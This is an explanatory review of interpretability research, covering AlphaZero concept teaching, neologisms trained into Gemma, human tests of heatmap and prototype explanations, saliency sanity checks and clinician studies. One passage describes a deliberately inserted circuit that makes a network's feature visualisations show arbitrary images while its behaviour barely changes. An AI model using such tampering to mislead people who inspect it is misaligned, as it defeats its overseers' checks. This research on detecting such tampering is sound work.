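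The bigger problem is that the study describes no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero's solutions may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves. They reply that players at this level look for unobvious ideas anyway, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. They used random positions as a comparison for the networks. The equivalent for people would be to show some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then give them the same final test. Since the student networks got better at random positions too, a general effect of this kind is a serious possibility.

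Each player also had different concepts to learn, so the study can't show whether a player improved because the concepts were easy or because the player learned quickly. The learning time was fixed, and more time might have produced deeper learning. The method also finds only concepts that lie along a single direction in AlphaZero's internal activity, one for each plan.

### Better moves and the same concept

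Suppose that the improvement is real. The players might still have learned something other than AlphaZero's concept.

Schut and colleagues scored the players' answers against AlphaZero's solutions, but a player can find the right move by luck or for a different reason. They also asked the players to summarise their thinking at each stage, but players think in plans and sequences of moves, while the concept is a list of weights on the network's activity. Many rules could also fit the same few puzzles. One grandmaster solved none of four puzzles for the bishop concept before training and two of four afterwards. That player may have learned to provoke weaknesses before sacrificing, or only to distrust natural moves.

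Negative examples would help here, as they would with the butterflies and moles. Every puzzle in the final test came from a concept that the player had studied, so the test could not detect a player who had only learned to "expect something odd". A better test would also include similar-looking positions where v·z is low and the natural move is best.

It is also unclear how far the vector explains AlphaZero's choices. Its weights were fitted to those choices, and other weights might fit them as well. As with a probe, finding a pattern in AlphaZero's activity doesn't show that AlphaZero uses it.

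The same question is open in Go, where players have learned from AI on a much larger scale. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how players improved after DeepMind's program AlphaGo broke with traditional strategies. They clearly learned something useful from its games, but their better results don't show whether they group positions as AlphaGo does.

### Words for machine concepts

The chess study used puzzles to teach concepts without naming them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words instead. Kim worked on both papers, which use her diagram of two overlapping circles, H for the concepts people have and M for those machines have.

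The chess concepts that McGrath and colleagues found in AlphaZero are ones that humans and machines share. Concepts that only humans have might include playing on an opponent's tiredness, which is no use to a program that trains against itself. Hewitt and colleagues use AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which astonished commentators, as an example of a concept that only machines have. They suspect that even some of the concepts that seem shared are different. If a network has a unit that tracks whether a text is positive or negative, researchers will be tempted to call it a "sentiment neuron" and assume that it matches what people mean by sentiment. A new label would remind them that it may not match.

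A useful word also has to be neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would be too specific, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys almost nothing. By this standard, "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too general to help much, and the full list of 16,384 weights is too specific.

### Do existing words suffice?

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words even if they can describe new ideas by combining old ones, because such descriptions would often be long and awkward. Without the word "house", for example, people would have to explain what they meant each time, and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

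This reply defends new words only as a convenience, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's title that understanding is impossible without them. The chick sexers are evidence against that stronger claim, because "round" and "pointy" were good enough once someone had worked out what to describe. *AI Finds A Way* also points out that language models can now explain game moves in English. Those explanations may be fluent but unfaithful, though using a new word wouldn't remove that risk.

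The bishop concept is a better argument for new words. Its English description is short enough but doesn't identify the right positions. A longer description might, but nobody has written one, so it is unclear whether existing words would suffice.

Two other objections are that researchers should aim for a complete map of a network's internal parts, or for an exact account with no abstraction. Hewitt and colleagues answer that scientists have mapped every neural connection in a small worm and still don't properly understand its behaviour, and that an account in terms of atoms would be absurd. Both answers show that detail isn't enough, but it may still be needed, because a detailed map could be the best way to find out whether a new word corresponds to anything in the network.

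### Will larger models converge on human concepts?

The convergence argument is that the two circles will merge as models grow. Language models could once barely write a coherent paragraph and now write good code and poetry, so the remaining differences may disappear too.

Hewitt and colleagues have two replies. The first is that models still react in ways that people can't make sense of, as when one meaningless word completely changes an answer. But this is a fact about the models of the time, and is little evidence of how larger ones will behave. The second is that a superhuman system can by definition do things that people can't, so the gap should widen. But better performance doesn't require different concepts. Schut and colleagues themselves list raw computing power as one way to become superhuman, and a program that used only human chess concepts but looked 20 moves ahead would beat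 everyone.

The evidence from chess is mixed on whether humans and machines converge on the same concepts. AlphaZero learned many human concepts without human games, as convergence would predict. But in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones.

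They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. It could also mean that the deeper layers no longer need the information, or hold it in a form the test couldn't detect. The comparison is also between layers of one network, while the convergence argument is about models of different sizes. A direct test would train networks of increasing size on the same games and check whether human concepts become easier or harder to find.

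### Teaching new words to language models

To show that their proposal could work, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers. For each new word, they added one list and trained only that list, using prompts that contained the word. Each prompt was paired with one response to encourage and one to discourage. The rest of the model stayed fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the new words.

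One word stood for keeping to a requested length. Without it, Gemma never met the test's length limits, which went up to 1,000 words. Adding the word made many more responses meet them. Another word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Adding this word made the guesses much more varied.

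People can use both words to tell the model what they want. The chess study needed to convey ideas from the model to people, and only the third experiment attempted this. Gemma scored its own responses out of 5, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. When they used the word to request "extremely" good responses, the scores averaged 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. Requests for "extremely not" good responses could produce refusals, which were often among the responses Gemma had scored lowest. People did learn something about the model this way, but they could have learned it by reading the scored responses.

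Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers, and asked the model, Gemma, what the words meant. On average, a word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples. Gemma then answered a questionnaire about each word, and a second model condensed the answers into a description. When the researchers put this description in the prompt in place of the word, it closed 83% of the gap.

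Ordinary English did nearly as well as the new words, which supports the view that existing words suffice, though most of these concepts already had English names and so weren't a hard test. A harder test used a new word for responses to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign higher probability, a property with no everyday name. Responses had this property 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples instead. But the new word was trained on far more than five examples, so the comparison doesn't show that a word works better than the examples it was learned from.

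Gemma's single-word synonyms were stranger. For a word trained to produce one-sentence answers, it gave "lack", which English speakers would be unlikely to read as a request for brevity. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its answers shortened from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a version of Gemini also became much briefer.

Other work uses new words to control models. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that new words changed a model's behaviour more effectively than a common form of extra training with the same data and settings. Their model sometimes made up more new words when asked to explain one. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes training a word through questions about an unwanted trait, using it as the model's standing instruction during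 further training, and removing it before the model is used.

### What a name adds to the examples

The models in these experiments learned the words, while the grandmasters learned from examples without words. Nobody seems to have tested whether giving people a new word for a machine's concept helps.

Labels would probably have helped the grandmasters learn the concepts. Without them, the players had to work out which puzzles belonged together as well as what the puzzles had in common. If the researchers had called the bishop concept "zorp", the players could have compared all the zorp puzzles side by side. They could also have discussed the idea with each other, asked whether a position would still be zorp without the pawn on h6, or corrected a colleague who used the word too broadly. The word would also have let them talk about positions beyond the examples they had seen. A simple experiment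 could test this by having two groups study the same puzzles, one with labels and one without, and then giving both a test that includes lookalikes.

But any list of weights, even a random one, can be given a label. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that new words don't make an explanation faithful, and propose judging a word by whether people can do something useful with it. Usefulness is too weak a test on its own. The description of the "wrong answer" word included an instruction to reply with a random string of characters. The description scored higher than the word itself, at 127% of the gap, but a random string is a wrong answer to nearly any question, so it could score well even if it didn't match the word's meaning in the model.

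Players could mark new positions as "zorp" or not, and the researchers could compare these marks with v·z. If the two matched, the players would have learned to recognise what the vector measures. The researchers could then suppress the activity along v and have AlphaZero choose its moves again. If the moves stayed the same, "zorp" would be a real pattern on the board that players can recognise, but not the reason for AlphaZero's play.

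## Whether people can tell a right explanation from a wrong one

The grandmasters could assume that AlphaZero's solutions were good, but someone using an image classifier gets an explanation for an answer that may be wrong and has to decide whether to accept that answer.

### Four explanations of the same bird

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people make this decision in 19 studies with 50 participants each. It compared two methods that show heatmaps, Grad-CAM and BagNet, with two that show prototype patches, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Grad-CAM calculates a heatmap for an ordinary network. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the picture, so its heatmap is part of the calculation. ProtoTree sorts a picture through yes-or-no steps, each depending on whether a certain prototype is present.

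All four methods classified the 200 bird species used in most research on prototypes. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to use the explanations rather than their knowledge of birds. In one task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and picked the correct one, so guessing would give 25%. The last column of the table covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly.

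| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct prediction picked out of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM (heatmap) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree (prototypes) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, so their acceptance is weak evidence that a prediction is right. When shown ProtoPNet's explanations, they accepted 73.2% of the right predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, a prediction they accept then has a 58% chance of being right (73.2 / (73.2 + 53.6)). For Grad-CAM, the chance is 52%.

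Grad-CAM's much higher score in the second task, 71.2%, depends on the model being right. When the model was wrong, people picked the correct species only 26.4% of the time. When they were asked instead which species the model had chosen, they were right 53.6% of the time on photographs the model got wrong. The heatmaps apparently give people some idea of which species the model chose, which helps them pick the correct one only when the model is right.

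Neither heatmaps nor prototypes were clearly better. People rejected wrong predictions most often with ProtoPNet, but the study didn't test the prototype methods on the four-way task when the model was wrong. People also took about twice as long to work through ProtoPNet's explanations as Grad-CAM's. Participants did poorly with ProtoTree even though they saw the model's earlier decisions, had to make only the last two themselves, and answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly.

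People still valued explanations, especially for high-risk tasks. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk task such as naming birds, or 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk task such as driving.

### Was the test fair to prototypes?

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that Kim and colleagues tested only two prototype methods, on one set of pictures, and asked for fine-grained ratings that people interpret differently. The rectangles around the prototypes could include parts of the bird that the model had not used. The display also grouped the prototypes by species and hid their similarity scores, although ProtoPNet adds up those scores to reach its answer.

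The objection about ratings doesn't apply to the task of picking one prediction out of four. Hiding the scores is a more serious fault if the aim is to test whether people understand the model. But it matters less for spotting errors, because the species ProtoPNet chooses has the highest total score even when the choice is wrong.

Davoodi and colleagues tested six prototype methods, and a seventh method for comparison, on pictures of birds, cars, and wild and domestic animals. People found 95% of the patches from the best method, TesNet, acceptable as a reason for naming the subject, and 66% of ProtoPNet's. But they judged a prototype to be similar to the region the method matched it with in the new picture only 43% of the time for TesNet and 40% for ProtoPNet.

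A prototype can work well without looking like the image region it matches, because it only has to be closer to pictures of its own class than to pictures of other classes. One version of TesNet sorted animals into seven groups with about 88% accuracy using a single prototype for each group, although the prototypes had very little in common with the regions they matched.

In the last experiment, people saw the ten prototypes that best matched a picture and tried to work out the model's answer. They succeeded 96% of the time with ProtoPNet. But each prototype came with a class number and a confidence level, so people could do well by picking the most common number without looking at the patches. The researchers also used only pictures for which these ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's answer. The result shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's final sum, but the task did not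 require them to judge whether the answer was right.

### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

An explanation can also look convincing when it has little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and recalculated the attribution maps after each step. The random numbers erase what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

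Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly did. In a further test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize which label went with which picture. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as it would for a properly trained network. Some of the maps also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network.

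Looking at the maps was a poor way to notice that they had changed. With the integrated gradients method, the outline of a bird remained visible after several parts of the network had been given random weights, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

Later research made these results less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed from those of a random network. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues pointed out that a map of random dots would easily pass the original test, because two sets of random dots don't resemble each other. Guided Backpropagation,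 which had failed that test, did better than simple gradients at identifying the regions where blurring lowered the network's score.

Binder and colleagues also explain why a good map might change only a little when the output layers are given random weights. The layers beneath them still hold what they learned. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the answer, whatever the later layers do, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after the change.

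Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists Guided Backpropagation as failing, but warns that the results depend on the implementation, the network and the images. The test can give reason to distrust a map, but it can't rule out that a map that passes is noise.

Feature visualisations have a similar weakness. These are artificial images that a program adjusts until they activate one unit in a network as strongly as possible, and people take them to show what the unit responds to. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a small circuit that tells photographs from such artificial images with 99.5% accuracy. With the circuit in place, a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. The circuit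 can make the visualisations show any other pattern, such as the Mona Lisa, and it lowers the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Someone would have to tamper with the network on purpose to do this, which Geirhos and colleagues accept may rarely be plausible. But they also found that ordinary networks process visualisations largely along different paths from photographs. They propose comparing these paths as a routine check, and designing networks whose structure makes visualisations more reliable.

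### Ten clinicians and a fetus's age

Most participants in these studies knew little about birds or neural networks, so experts might use explanations better. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of fetuses from 65 images of the head. The sonographers were experts on the subject but had not trained to judge age by eye, because they normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart.

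Participants first made their estimates alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with explanations as well. The model was a version of ProtoPNet, and its explanations were heatmaps and regions of training images that supposedly looked like regions of the new image. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanations. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from practice, since everyone completed the stages in the same order. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the group would have done better by copying it.

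Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, two of the ten clinicians reduced their errors by 7.1 days each, but four did worse, two of them by more than four days. One of these two reported losing interest in the algorithm's estimates and stopped looking at them. Another clinician who did worse couldn't make clear sense of the explanations and relied on personal skill instead. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI didn't predict who would benefit.

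In his thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (2024), Nicolson concludes that explanations can reduce trust and performance if they don't match how users reach a decision. The clinicians' comments fit this idea. Clinicians think in terms of measurements and landmarks, and one objected that the model used areas too obscured to analyse with the naked eye. But the journal article presents the mismatch as a hypothesis, and the fall in average agreement with "I trust the algorithm", from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, was not significant. The clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly.

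Other studies of clinicians have found mixed effects on trust. According to the review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, four of seven studies of medical imaging found that explanations increased trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers' average trust fell from 3.9 to 3.2 out of 5, but they had seen both heatmaps and the model's yes-or-no answers, and either could have caused the drop. Greater trust isn't necessarily an improvement, since Kim and colleagues' participants trusted many explanations they should have rejected.

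### Right labels with false reasons

Models that handle both pictures and text can explain their answers in sentences, which people find easier to read than heatmaps. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) gave four such models one or five labelled pictures of each category and had them classify a new picture. The models had to give either a label alone or a label with a short explanation, a list of features, a set of if-then rules, or statements in formal logic.

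Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with only a label to 90.1% with formal logic. This effect is less general than the title suggests. A short explanation in plain language lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points, and most of the drop with formal logic came from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. The other three lost less than one point on average. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the drop may be smaller now.

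The quality of the explanations is a bigger concern, because a model could name a flower correctly but give the wrong number of petals. Another model scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Plain-language explanations averaged 4.95 for being easy to understand and 4.84 for logical coherence, but only 3.69 for naming features that set the category apart from the alternatives. Scores on that last criterion were the most consistently correlated with correct answers, at 0.21 to 0.35 depending on the form of explanation. Looking for distinguishing features would therefore help a reader somewhat, but the reader would still miss many wrong answers.

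### A path, a crest and a patch of texture

Fok and Weld argue that these results are disappointing because an explanation improves a person's decisions mainly when it lets the person verify the answer, and a description of how the model works seldom does. When a model is wrong for a reason that sounds good, the user can't spot the error from its explanation. A model can also be right for a bad reason, and then the user may reject a correct answer or have to solve the problem from scratch.

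Fok and Weld compared 29 decision tasks from earlier studies to find where people helped by a program did better than either the people or the program alone. This happened in all five tasks where they judged that the explanation let people verify the program's answer. It also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did as well when they saw only the program's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld made their judgments about verification after the studies' results were published. None of the five tasks involved photographs. One used mazes, and the other four used text questions.

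One of their calculations shows how valuable verification can be. Suppose a person classifies pictures into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, and a program is right only 10% of the time. If the program's explanations let the person recognise every correct answer, the person can accept those and classify the remaining pictures alone. If the person and the program make mistakes independently, the expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. Even a very poor program helps a little, because the person rejects its wrong answers.

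The path drawn through a maze comes close to this ideal, since the user only needs to know what counts as a wall.

Looking at a bird is an easy way to check part of an explanation, but not all of it. Suppose a program identifies a bird as species A rather than species B and gives its crest as the reason. Anyone can see whether the crest is there, but the user also needs a field guide to confirm that A has a crest and B doesn't. If a third species in the area has one too, the crest rules out B but doesn't show that the bird is A. A missing crest isn't conclusive either, since some birds can flatten theirs.

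Now suppose the reason is that the bars on the bird's flank are slightly finer than those of species B. A highlighted patch shows the user where to look, but the user can't judge whether the bars are finer without a picture of B. Side-by-side photographs and practice would help, but doctors who practised spotting the differences between men's and women's retinas still chose wrongly in a third of pairs. A program could instead measure the width of the bars, as researchers measured the retinal vessels. The user could then compare the width with a published range, but would have to trust the program.

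### Relying only on what can be checked

One response is to rely only on answers that a person can verify. Verification has the advantage of checking the answer at hand. If a program's path through a maze crosses a wall, a person can see that it is wrong, however good the program's record is and even if nobody has tested the program on that kind of maze. Without such a check, a mistake may go unnoticed until it does damage.

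The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's creators, argues against using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She says a separate explanation can't agree completely with a black box, because if it did, it could replace the black box. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, so the user has to doubt both the answer and the explanation. Rudin recommends models whose own calculations people can follow, and denies that these must be much less accurate. ProtoPNet gives her some support, since its accuracy on birds was close to that of ordinary networks.

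But people can follow a calculation without being able to tell whether its result is right. Three of the four methods that Kim and colleagues tested were interpretable by design, and people accepted 54% to 63% of these three methods' wrong predictions. Fok and Weld report that the supposed advantage of interpretable models over separate explanations has had no significant effect on people's decisions. The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) notes that researchers don't yet consider prototype models a valuable alternative to explaining ordinary networks afterwards. Rudin's recommendation is stronger for engineers, who can look for faults in a model before anyone uses it and have more time than a user with a single picture.

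A strict rule would also have required the clinicians to ignore estimates that cut their average error by almost eight days, because they could not verify an estimate from the image. Even when people can check, they may get it wrong. A user who associates wolves with snow will approve a heatmap that highlights the snow. A crest may identify a bird in one country but not in another where several species have crests, so the user has to notice that the old check no longer works.

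### Trusting a predictor on its record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they had good reason to, because they could see that it worked. By the same reasoning, a classifier that has given correct answers in thousands of careful tests deserves trust even if nobody can explain its answers. One of the clinicians took this view and said that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was as much explanation as they needed. This clinician's estimates fell within the model's range on every image, and staying within it was sensible because the model's average error was much smaller.

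Fok and Weld defend a similar standard: people should rely on either themselves or the program, depending on which is more likely to be right given what they know beforehand. If a person is right 60% of the time and a program 99.999% of the time, following the program is reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong. However, someone who always follows the program can never do better than the program.

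A longer test record gives stronger evidence of a classifier's accuracy. If a classifier makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent tests, one can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. After 300 tests without a mistake, one can be equally confident only that the rate is below 1 in 100. Both limits apply only to new cases that resemble the tested ones.

Fok and Weld illustrate the problem with a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works well but can go wrong in snow. Experienced photographers recognise a snowy scene and set the exposure themselves, but users of an image classifier often don't know which kinds of images are likely to make it fail. One of the networks that predicted sex from retinal photographs did much worse on hospital patients with disease at the centre of the retina than in the health study used to train it. A doctor who knew only the health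 study results would have trusted the network too much, with no reason to doubt its predictions for those patients in particular.

Drugs have this problem too, since the results of a trial in one group of patients may not apply to another. Regulators can limit a drug to the groups in which it has been tested and watch for side effects after approval. A hospital could likewise test a classifier on its own patients and keep testing it, provided that someone eventually learns the right answers. If those answers come from people looking at the same pictures, the test results can be misleading. For example, annotators who mistake black jaguars for leopards will count a network as correct when it makes the same mistake.

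### Predicting what an edit will do

An engineer can also test an explanation indirectly by editing the picture, as with the dots in the jaguar's rosettes. If a network identifies a bird as species A because of its crest, then erasing the crest should lower the score for A, and adding a crest to a picture of species B should raise it. The engineer can write down these predictions first, run the edits on hundreds of photographs, and reject the explanation if the predictions fail. This would reveal, for example, a network that identifies wolves by the snow around them. Nobody has to judge whether the explanation looks convincing, so the method also works for textures that people can't see or name.

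Such tests are among the best available for faithfulness, but a successful test doesn't show that the network's answer is right. It could prove that the network relied on the crest even though the crest belongs to a different species from the one the network named.

Editing a picture to test an explanation can also mislead. Binder and colleagues note that covering part of a picture produces an image unlike ordinary photographs, so the score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the feature is gone. Replacing the region with a blurred copy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Editing can also make a feature the network uses seem unimportant, because the network may have other cues for the same thing. For example, networks could still predict race from chest X-rays after any one square was removed.

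A test result may also not hold when conditions change. A network may rely on the crest in sharp daylight photographs but on the shape of the body at dusk, when the crest is hard to see. To find this out, the engineer has to realise that the light might matter and repeat the edits on photographs taken at dusk.

Testing every explanation by hand is slow, so researchers may have one model edit the pictures or judge another model's explanations. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues used a version of GPT-5 as their judge. Three researchers scored 192 of the same results, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs above 0.60 on six of the nine qualities. This is reasonable agreement on average, but it doesn't show that the judge detects the particular mistakes the other models tend to make.

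A second opinion can be almost useless if it repeats the mistakes of the first. Suppose a classifier and a checker each distinguish jaguars from leopards with 90% accuracy. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of the pictures and are both wrong on 1%, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is only about 1.2%. If both learned from the same photographs and fail on the same cats, they always agree and are still wrong 10% of the time. A DNA sample from the cat would be a much better check than a second network, because it doesn't depend on what the cat looks like.
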